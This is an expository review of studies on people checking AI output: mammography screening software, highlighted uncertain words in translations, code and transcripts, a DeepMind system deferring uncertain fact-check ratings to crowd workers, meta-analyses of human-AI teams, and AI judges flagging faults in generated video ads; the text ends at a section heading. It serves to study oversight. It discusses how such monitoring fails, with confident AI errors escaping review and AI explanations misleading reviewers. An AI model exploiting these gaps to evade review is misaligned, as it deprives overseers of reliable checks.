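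In January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The closest evidence from routine care comes from Denmark's capital region, where one radiologist instead of two began reading the examinations that the software scored as low-risk. Cancer detection then rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading workload fell by 34%. Because this evidence compares two periods, other changes in the programme could have contributed. Several Swedish regions have since adopted AI-supported screening.

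*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers about 463,000 women in Germany, where two radiologists still read every examination. Radiologists could choose to use software that labelled some examinations as normal and warned them if they were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Because radiologists decided when to use it, the comparison relies on statistical adjustment.

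The German warning appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, much like the delayed marks in the experiments. It appeared for 3,959 of about 261,000 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, and 204 of those women had cancer. Follow-up for interval cancers was incomplete, so the results do not show how many cancers radiologists missed after a normal label or a dismissed warning.

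## Highlighting doubtful words in translations and code

Translation and coding tools can colour the words most likely to be wrong, much as marks on a mammogram direct a radiologist to a spot in the image. The reviewer still sees the whole text. Highlights could raise d1, the share of marked errors she corrects, but also lower d2, the share of unmarked errors she corrects, as computer-aided detection seems to have done with radiologists.

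### How software scores single words

Word-level quality estimation predicts which words of a machine translation are wrong without comparing it to a correct translation. Supervised methods train a model on translations in which people have marked the errors. One widely used model, XCOMET, marks the stretches of a translation it predicts are wrong and rates how serious each error is.

Unsupervised methods use the translation model's own uncertainty. In one version, the software computes each word's probability ten times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. It then highlights the words whose probability varies a lot.

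Language models that write text or code offer a simpler signal, because they compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) they produce. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe how to turn these probabilities into colours. The software ignores punctuation, averages the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's tokens, and computes

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

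A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.29. The software highlights words in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty, and the reader can set the minimum uncertainty for a word to be highlighted.

Highlighting cannot mark a word that the software has left out. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested confidence scores in automatic speech transcripts and had to exclude 7,489 missing words, because a missing word has no score.

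### Improbable code and wrong code

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that adds up a list of payments. Several names would suit the function, so the one the model writes may have a probability of only 30%. The model then mistakenly starts adding at the second payment instead of the first, and gives this mistake a probability of 95%. Software that highlights improbable tokens will mark the harmless name and miss the mistake, just as a filter for unusual letters can stop a correct payment and pass a wrong deadline.

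An early experiment tested whether a different kind of highlight would help more. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three flawed Python programs that OpenAI's Codex had written in 2022, with ten minutes for each program. Sixteen of the programmers had never used a code-completion tool. Each participant corrected one program without highlights, one with the improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on every token that at least four of six other programmers had edited when correcting the same program beforehand. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

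| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Participants were significantly faster with highlights on edited tokens than with highlights on improbable ones. The speed advantage of highlighting edited tokens over having no highlights was borderline, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

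Highlighting the improbable tokens barely affected how often participants changed them. They changed 26% of these tokens when they were highlighted and 23% of the same tokens when they were not. Highlighting the tokens that others had edited raised the share that participants changed from 47% to 65%.

The published rates imply that, excluding the faulty tokens that the other programmers had edited, participants changed roughly 13% of tokens whether or not they saw these highlights. The last row of the table seems to show participants neglecting the plain code because the 21% without highlights includes those faulty tokens. On this evidence, the highlights raised d1 without lowering d2.

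One program, which converted numbers to base 7, did contain an error outside the highlights. It also added a stray zero to every result, and the highlight covered only that zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in a case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine participants who had this highlight submitted the program with the second error, compared with two of the eleven who had no highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlight misled anyone.

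The better highlights relied on people's earlier corrections to the same code, which a working tool would not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on records of programmers' edits. Their experiment shows what such a model might achieve if it predicted edits very well.

### Professional translators in QE4PE

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of 51 documents, about 6,800 words of social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

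The translators worked in four groups, each with three people per language. The first group saw plain text. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed in an earlier round. The third saw XCOMET's supervised highlights, and the fourth saw unsupervised highlights from the ten-run method. Sarti and colleagues had measured everyone's speed beforehand and spread fast and slow translators evenly across the groups. Twelve other translators then marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 passages per language.

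No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the person than on the highlighting. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators given highlights were slower than when they later worked without them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix.

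Highlights increased the share of text that Italian translators changed from 5% to 12–16%, but reduced the share that Dutch translators changed from 14% to 9–11%.

The Dutch translators may have assumed that unhighlighted text was correct. In social media posts, those who saw highlights changed 7–11% of the unhighlighted text, while those who saw none changed 15–17% of the same text. But one of the three Dutch translators who saw no highlights changed 32% of the text in these posts, compared with 7% and 18% for the other two, so much of the gap may come from one person's habits. The Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than those who didn't, even in the unhighlighted text. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may play a part, but with three people per group, culture is hard to separate from individual style.

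### Whether better highlights led to better translations

The errors that remained after editing are better evidence of quality than the number of edits, since a translator can change a sentence that was already correct. The table gives the average number of remaining errors per translator in the sampled passages.

| | Italian, serious errors | Italian, all errors | Dutch, serious errors | Dutch, all errors |
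|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 150 | 39 | 134 |
| No highlights | 19 | 98 | 24 | 101 |
| Human-made highlights | 6 | 44 | 32 | 120 |
| Supervised highlights | 28 | 99 | 30 | 134 |
| Unsupervised highlights | 42 | 119 | 18 | 84 |

In Italian, translators with human-made highlights left less than half as many errors as any other group, but in Dutch they left more errors than translators with unsupervised highlights or no highlights. Automatic highlights had no consistent advantage over plain text. In Italian, translators with either kind of automatic highlight left more serious errors than those with plain text. Overall quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed little between the conditions.

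These results don't support the assumption that highlights will help once they are accurate enough. But the human-made highlights were an imperfect guide to errors, because they marked what other translators had chosen to change, including matters of taste.

Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors, which give a clearer test because nobody could dispute them. For example, they deleted a "not", swapped two numbers, and replaced one enzyme's name with another.

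| | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Human-made highlights | 65% | 63% |
| Supervised highlights | 62% | 60% |
| Unsupervised highlights | 100% | 60% |

Every kind of highlight helped, but highlighting all the errors helped no more than highlighting 62% of them. In the unsupervised condition, the highlights covered every planted error and translators still left 40% of those errors in the text, so the limit there was how translators used the highlights.

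Alert fatigue may explain part of this. The unsupervised highlights covered 16–20% of the text, and translators changed only about a fifth to a quarter of the highlighted text. Several translators called the highlights a distraction, and some said they ignored the colours and checked every sentence because they had found errors outside the highlights. Yet even with human-made highlights, translators changed only 37% of the highlighted text in Italian and 26% in Dutch. Only one translator who worked with human-made highlights described them as helpful.

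Results for the planted errors show little sign that missing highlights did harm. The supervised method failed to highlight three of the errors in both languages, and translators who used it corrected 36% of these, compared with 39% for translators who saw plain text. The difference was large for one of the three, an unwarranted addition to the text. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with supervised highlights did.

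The highlights raised the share of planted errors that translators corrected from 44% to at least 60%. Yet most translators said the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The improvement suggests that they were wrong, but a translation agency that asked its staff whether to keep the highlights would probably drop them.

### Errors that the colours still miss

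In recent tests, the share of errors that were highlighted depended heavily on the method. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a model that reads old Nepali manuscripts had low confidence in only 236 of its 941 errors, or 25%.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question finds more errors. For *SpanUQ* (2026), five people checked 2,000 passages from a language model's answers against outside sources. The software had rated 291 of the passages as highly uncertain, and 77.7% of these were wrong. Of the rest, 8.6% were wrong, because the model had repeated the same false claim in every sample. These figures imply that the software flagged about 61% of the wrong passages.

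A language model that searches a text for false passages can find even more. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), one such detector found 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that the benchmark lists as false. Marking even a few words of a passage counted as finding it. Another model examined the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If that is right and the other labels are correct, the detector found closer to 89% of the false passages.

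### Underlined words in speech transcripts

Higher recall helps only if people correct more errors in total. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with 36 native German speakers, who corrected speech transcripts while the recording played and could not replay it. Each person corrected one transcript without highlights, one with a wavy red line under about 4% of the words, and one with lines under 13–21%.

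Participants' corrections reduced the error rate by 47% without highlights, 48% with few highlights and 45% with many. Yet with few highlights, the odds that a participant changed a highlighted error were 2.6 times the odds for an error that wasn't highlighted. With many highlights, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants may have shifted their attention from errors that weren't underlined to errors that were, which would raise d1 and lower d2. But the software may also have underlined errors that people would have noticed anyway. Kuhn and colleagues did not report how often people corrected the same errors without underlining, so we can't tell the two explanations apart. Because the recording kept running, time spent on a false alarm left less time for the next words. Someone who could pause the recording might benefit more from the underlining.

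The highlights were not very accurate. In a separate test of nine speech recognition systems on English recordings, confidence scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and between 41% and 55% of the flags marked a real error. These figures overstate how accurate the scores would be in practice, because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the correct words.

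### Coloured words in medical answers

Colouring uncertain words can also make readers more willing to accept an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people without medical jobs to judge a language model's answers to eight medical questions. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw uncertain words in red, another saw no uncertainty information, a third saw scores for the whole answer, and a fourth saw scores for each step of the reasoning.

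People who saw the coloured words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They agreed more often both when the model was right (89% compared with 83%) and when it was wrong (57% compared with 52%). The gains and losses cancelled out, so both groups were about 65% accurate.

Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so a false answer may contain few red words and look more reliable than it would without colours. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. People who instead saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people without uncertainty information, so they had less independent evidence for correcting the model.

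Highlights can also make people too suspicious. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlights on uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 5,151 people, using confidence and source labels instead of coloured words. The labels slightly changed what people thought of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

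Some tools highlight the evidence for an answer instead of the doubtful words. In *HoT* (2025), a model tagged the facts in a question that its answer relied on, and the interface coloured them. With these highlights, people checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster, but they were also more inclined to believe an answer was right. A reviewer who wants to catch errors would have to look for the facts the model left uncoloured.

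## Sending an AI fact-checker's uncertain ratings to people

A translator who works with highlights still reads the whole text, but an AI fact-checker can rate most sentences itself and pass only the uncertain ones to people. This arrangement is called human-at-the-loop. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such a system at Google DeepMind. They had a reference answer for every sentence, including those the AI would have settled alone, so they could also identify errors that no reviewer would have seen.

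### The sentences and the AI rater

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example Jain and colleagues made up to illustrate the material, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the claim to check is that certain nutrients act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence in the test set as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

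The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims did.

Jain and colleagues ran the rater 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 of the runs followed the required format, and the most common verdict among those runs became the AI's rating. The confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the rating. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the confidence could not fall below one half.

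If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's rating stood. Otherwise, people decided. With 33 valid runs, at least 21 had to agree for the AI's rating to stand, because 21 gave a confidence of 0.64 and 20 gave 0.61. People therefore received only the sentences on which the AI's runs were fairly evenly split. This is selective prediction, with agreement among runs as the confidence score.

For the human ratings, Jain and colleagues hired 475 people through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies. The participants had passed a filter for general competence but were not selected for skill at fact-checking. They researched the sentences online without help from the AI. Each sentence received between five and six ratings on average, and the most common one became the human rating. Because participants rated all 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues could later work out what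 any threshold would have achieved.

### How the combined accuracy comes about

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The last column follows from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 deferred sentences | The other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
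| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.4% |

The AI rated about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences correctly. About 169 of these were among the 280 sentences deferred to people, which leaves 1,513 correct AI ratings that were not reviewed. People rated about 200 of the deferred sentences correctly, bringing the total to 1,713 correct ratings, or 89.3%.

The combined system therefore got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone and made about one-eighth fewer errors. This gain of 1.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). At the participants' average pace of 25 ratings an hour, rating 280 sentences five or six times each would take about 60 hours. Each additional correct sentence therefore took about two hours of work, which may be worthwhile for medical claims but hardly for claims about lakes and algae.

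Deferral helped because different sentences were difficult for people and for the AI. The AI was 32 points less accurate on the sentences it deferred than on those it kept, while people were only 11 points less accurate. If people's accuracy had dropped as much as the AI's, they would have done worse than the AI on the deferred sentences too, and deferral would have lowered overall accuracy.

The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. But the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold. The paper gives two conflicting figures for people's accuracy on the whole set, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix, but both are lower than the AI's.

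### The errors that no reviewer saw

The AI made about 236 errors, about 111 on the 280 deferred sentences and the other 125 on sentences it settled alone. Flag recall was therefore 47%, and flag precision was 40%. Even if reviewers had rated all 280 sentences correctly, combined accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

In these 125 sentences, more than 62% of the AI's valid runs agreed on the wrong verdict. Checking whether samples agree does not catch this kind of repeated mistake.

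Sending the remaining 1,638 sentences to the same people would have increased the number of errors. They rated about 82% of those sentences correctly, so they would have made about 292 errors, compared with the AI's 125. They would have corrected some of the AI's confident mistakes but changed many more of its correct ratings to wrong ones. Catching the confident mistakes requires better reviewers or a different signal that identifies which confident ratings are wrong.

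About 7.6% of the AI ratings accepted without review were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about eight errors. The people checking the sample would have to be more accurate than the Prolific participants, or their own mistakes would outnumber the AI's.

### Nine ways to help the reviewers

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was already doubtful, because the AI was less accurate than people on those sentences.

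They divided a new round of participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. The second saw the AI's web searches and their results, and the third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of two complete fact-checks, one for and one against the sentence's accuracy.

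Suppose the sentence is "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C." The evidence group might see one quotation stating that adults need 40 milligrams a day and another stating that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams, and would have to draw the conclusion themselves. Groups shown the reasoning and the verdict would also read why the AI rated the sentence accurate.

The table shows the average accuracy of single ratings on the 280 deferred sentences. Single ratings are less accurate than majorities, so these figures are not comparable with those in the previous table. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

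| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | – | – |

Only the group with search results and quoted evidence did significantly better than the group without help. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped participants more than the evidence alone when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. These two effects almost cancelled out.

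At these rates, a participant with average accuracy and no help would correct 68 of the AI's 111 wrong sentence ratings and wrongly change 49 of its 169 correct ones. With quoted evidence, the participant would correct 71 and wrongly change 35. With the reasoning and verdicts as well, the participant would correct 50 and wrongly change 24.

The evidence therefore hardly increased the number of AI errors that people caught, with d1 in the catch-rate formula rising only from about 0.62 to 0.64. It mainly kept people from going wrong where the AI had been right. An organisation that cares most about catching the AI's errors would gain much less from this kind of help than the overall accuracy suggests.

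When the AI was wrong about a sentence, participants who saw its overall verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than the unaided group. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. For participants who saw only the verdict, the drop was not statistically significant. Over-reliance occurred despite warnings in several places in the interface that the AI's output could be misleading, an instruction in the introduction to use it critically, and a bonus equal to an hour's pay for participants who reached 80% accuracy.

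Quotations may be less harmful than explanations because readers have to work out for themselves what the quotations show. With an explanation, the reasoning is already laid out, and readers have to spot any mistake in an argument that looks complete. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations made participants think more analytically. But participants also spent longer on each sentence when they had any form of help, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

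The AI may also have found the right quotations and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues counted a case as an AI error if the final verdict was wrong, even if the evidence was sound, so the result doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. If the AI had quoted only sources that supported its mistake, the group with evidence might have followed it as readily as the others followed its verdict.

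The debate avoided over-reliance, but it also did not help when the AI was right. Participants had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest version, and some may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better debate might still work.

The advantage of quoted evidence is also less certain than it looks. The comparison with the unaided group had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine. If no form of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would show a difference this clear about one time in five. The evidence group did not differ significantly from most of the other assisted groups.

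### What happened as the raters gained practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran the evidence version again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. This raised the combined accuracy of the AI and the people to 91.3%, the best result in the study, with about 30% fewer errors than the AI alone.

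But anyone who had taken part in an earlier round could join this one, so participants with help had more practice, on average, than the first-round participants without it. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore combines the effects of help and practice.

In a later round, Jain and colleagues tested evidence, fuller forms of help and no help at the same time, in the same pool of people, who by then had more experience. Accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% for single ratings on the whole set, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 deferred sentences. Practice had thus improved accuracy by about as much as the quoted evidence had for the earlier group.

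The evidence no longer made a significant difference to combined accuracy, which was 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. When participants saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, their accuracy on the deferred sentences fell to 70.0%, significantly below the unaided group, and combined accuracy was 88.9%.

Experienced participants had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. A wrong verdict could also do more damage, because more of their own judgments were already correct. An insurance office that tests an AI assistant on newly hired clerks could see a clear benefit and then lose it within months as they gain experience. It would have to repeat the comparison with experienced clerks, including a group that works without the assistant.

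Deferral still improved accuracy. People without help did better than the AI on the 280 sentences, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. Having people rate every sentence with help would not have achieved this, because even with help they were less accurate on the whole set than the AI alone.

### When a combination beats the better partner

This result contrasts with the average loss that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found across 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of the human or the AI working alone. These figures are Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

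The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one study in the analysis, people classified both hotel reviews and pictures of birds with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
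| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

In the DeepMind study, the AI did better than people across the full set of sentences, as it did with the hotel reviews. Deferral gave people only the part of the work where they did better than the AI. It also prevented them from overruling the AI on the other sentences, where they would have done more harm than good.

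Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that, when people saw explanations, results differed with whether they also learned the correct answers. Human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 when people never learned the answers, and better by 0.3 when they did, though the second estimate is uncertain. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

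If feedback does help, reviewers of deferred cases are at a disadvantage. They see only cases where the AI was unsure, and often nobody knows the right answer until much later. Planted errors would give them some feedback.

The average loss from working with AI depends on which studies are included. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence on generative AI is less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The first figure draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. Excluding the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

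In this update, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. That fits the DeepMind result, but the update's finding is correlational, and dividing a task into parts differs from dividing a set of cases. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Attempts to repeat the gain on other tasks

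Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers at DeepMind, also led two follow-up studies on a wider range of tasks. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose founders left Google DeepMind to develop this approach. Both studies had disappointing results, which are more credible because they come from people who want the method to succeed.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. Deferring its uncertain answers to people raised this to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions.

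On the questions where the AI was least confident, people without help were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. In the DeepMind study, people did better than the AI on the sentences where it had low confidence. Sending uncertain ratings to people helps only when they have that advantage.

When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on these questions rose to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

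*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more room for improvement from choosing between human and AI judgments, but no reliable way to achieve it. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority judgment was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The majority was right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing the right judgment when they differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

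Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence score and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better, though some combinations did improve on it. The model's stated confidence was informative (AUROC 0.73 for Sonnet), but not enough to show reliably when to prefer the human answer.

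Help from the AI again made people worse at catching its errors. Without help, the human majority was right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. When raters could choose from up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, that share fell to 20.6%, even though the answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores. Neither follow-up tested quotations without the AI's conclusions, so we don't know whether the advantage of quoted evidence extends to these tasks.

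The DeepMind system worked under favourable conditions. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and factual claims usually have sources that a person can look up. The AI and the answers it checked are several generations old, and a newer model might leave fewer sentences that crowd workers can rate more accurately than it does.

Professional fact-checkers might do better than crowd workers on the deferred sentences, and perhaps well enough on the others to justify a higher threshold, which would send them some of the 125 errors that the AI made with confidence. But the study used trained fact-checkers only to supply the correct answers, so it does not show how much they would add as reviewers.

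## AI judges that point out faults in generated advertisements

An AI judge is a critic model whose flags describe the suspected fault, so the reviewer has a specific claim to check. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied such judges at Anoki, a company whose software turns a shop's product pages into 15-second video ads. Each ad has four or five generated scenes with narration and captions. The video can misrepresent the product, for example with an added pocket on a pair of trousers or garbled text on a label.

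### How the judges produce findings

Anoki's reviewers answer six questions about each ad, covering the product, the rest of the scene, pronunciation, script, sound and captions, and each question has its own judge. The product judge, a model that can process video, compares every scene with the shop's photos. For each finding, it gives the time, the place in the picture and the photo it relied on. For pronunciation, software transcribes the narration, and a language model checks where the transcript differs from the script. The script judge compares each claim with the product listing. It flagged a narrator who called a suitcase "unbreakable" because the listing described it only as tough and scratch-resistant.

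Agarwaal and colleagues tuned the product judge for high flag recall, because a missed fault can reach customers. They tested it on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before any judge existed. The judge flagged 26 of the 29 faulty scenes but also 30 of the 91 clean ones, so its flag precision was 46%. A stricter setting would have raised precision to 71% but flagged only 15 of the 29 faulty scenes.

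In the main study, five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads with a total of 562 scenes. Each flagged question carried the label "Auto-flagged", with the findings listed beneath it. Reviewers had to give every finding a thumbs up or a thumbs down before submitting a review, and a thumbs up copied the finding into their answer. They also had to answer the unflagged questions and could add faults that the judges had missed.

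The product judge flagged 70% of all the scenes and 91% of those in which any reviewer marked the product as wrong. The 91% should be compared with a baseline of about 70%, because software that picked 70% of the scenes at random would find about that share of the faulty ones. The 91% is also partly circular, because many of the reviewers' marks were copies of the judge's findings.

Agarwaal and colleagues consider a false flag a minor problem, since rejecting it takes one click. Accepting it does much more harm, because the company's rules reject a whole ad if one scene has a wrong product. Suppose an ad has five clean scenes, and the judge has a 33% chance of wrongly flagging each one, as in the 120-scene test. If the false flags are independent, 86% of such ads get at least one. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one in four of these flags would reject about 35% of all clean five-scene ads.

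This rule alone would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads based on the majority's marks, but a person can overrule it and send an ad for editing instead.

### The same ads with the judges hidden

Two reviewers later checked 60 of the ads (280 scenes) without seeing any judge findings. One was new to the ads, and the other had reviewed the same 60 about two weeks earlier with the findings on screen.

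The returning reviewer had marked the product as wrong in 57% of the scenes with the findings, but marked 19% without them. The newcomer marked 33%. The two reviewers averaged 26% without the findings, compared with 58% for the majority in the main study.

The findings changed what reviewers marked, but they may have either exposed faults people overlook or persuaded people to mark sound scenes. The newcomer's marks provide little evidence that the judge was right. The judge had flagged 74% of the scenes the newcomer marked, hardly more than the 68% it flagged across all the scenes in these ads. Either the newcomer missed most of the real faults, or many of the flags were wrong.

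In the main study, reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings, although only 46% of the judge's flags were right in the 120-scene test. Both figures can hold because a larger share of flags is right when more scenes are faulty. If the judge's error rates were the same in the main study as in the test, a flag rate of 70% would mean that about 65% of the scenes were faulty and 84% of the flags were right, so reviewers would have been slightly too strict. But if only 26% of the scenes were faulty, as judged by the two reviewers who worked without the findings, at most 37% of the flags could be right, and at least half of the findings that reviewers accepted would have been wrong.

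Nobody labelled the main study's scenes independently, so the data do not show which account is closer to the truth. The 120-scene test may also make the judge look better than it is, because the judge's designers used those same scenes to choose its design and left out 26 others on which the labellers disagreed.

The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags, or 82%. This rate seems about right, because in a separate sample a listener who had not seen the judge's output confirmed only 21% of such flags. Among product findings, reviewers accepted 90% of those about garbled text and 61% of those about shape, colour, logo or markings. A reviewer can immediately hear a mispronounced word or see gibberish on a label, but to check the shape of a trimmer's wheel she has to compare it with a photo. False flags may therefore do the most harm when they take effort to check.

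### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers who saw the judge's findings agreed fairly well on the product. Their kappa was 0.61 on ads with three reviews, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two reviewers who worked without the findings had a kappa of only 0.17.

People who follow the same advice agree with each other even when the advice is wrong. If two reviewers had copied every flag in the 120-scene test, they would have agreed on every scene, for a kappa of 1. Both would have been wrong about 33 scenes, the 30 clean ones that the judge flagged and the 3 faulty ones that it missed. A reviewer who marked nothing would have been wrong about only the 29 faulty scenes.

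Agarwaal and colleagues also report that when the judge had not flagged a product problem, usually only one reviewer marked it (26 of 29 cases, compared with 30 of 260 for flagged problems). They take this as a sign that unflagged faults are easy to miss. But a problem that only one reviewer marks may also be a mistake, and a flag can lead several reviewers to make the same mistake.

### Fading attention and the cost of a review

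The returning reviewer marked fewer and fewer scenes when working without findings. The table gives the share of scenes in which each reviewer marked the product as wrong.

| | First 20 ads | Middle 20 ads | Last 20 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning reviewer, findings hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Returning reviewer, findings shown | 61% | 50% | 59% |
| Newcomer, findings hidden | 31% | 37% | 30% |

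The returning reviewer's median time per ad also fell, from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The second row suggests that the last 20 ads didn't have many fewer faults than the first, so fading attention is a plausible explanation, as is boredom with ads already seen. The newcomer also sped up, from 4.3 minutes to 2.5, but kept marking about as many scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results. Steady marking with the findings on screen doesn't prove steady attention either, because a tired reviewer can still click thumbs up.

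A review took a median of 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 without, or about $1.40 and $1.00 at $20 an hour. The real difference may be smaller, because one of the two reviewers without findings already knew the ads. The other, who didn't, took 3.4 minutes. Timing started when a reviewer answered the first question, which was about the product, so all these figures exclude the time spent checking the product beforehand.

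Extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the extra marks. In reviews of at least 4.1 minutes without findings, reviewers marked only 35% of the scenes, while the majority in the main study marked 65% of the scenes in the same ads. But this check has the same gap in its timing.

### What five internal reviewers can show

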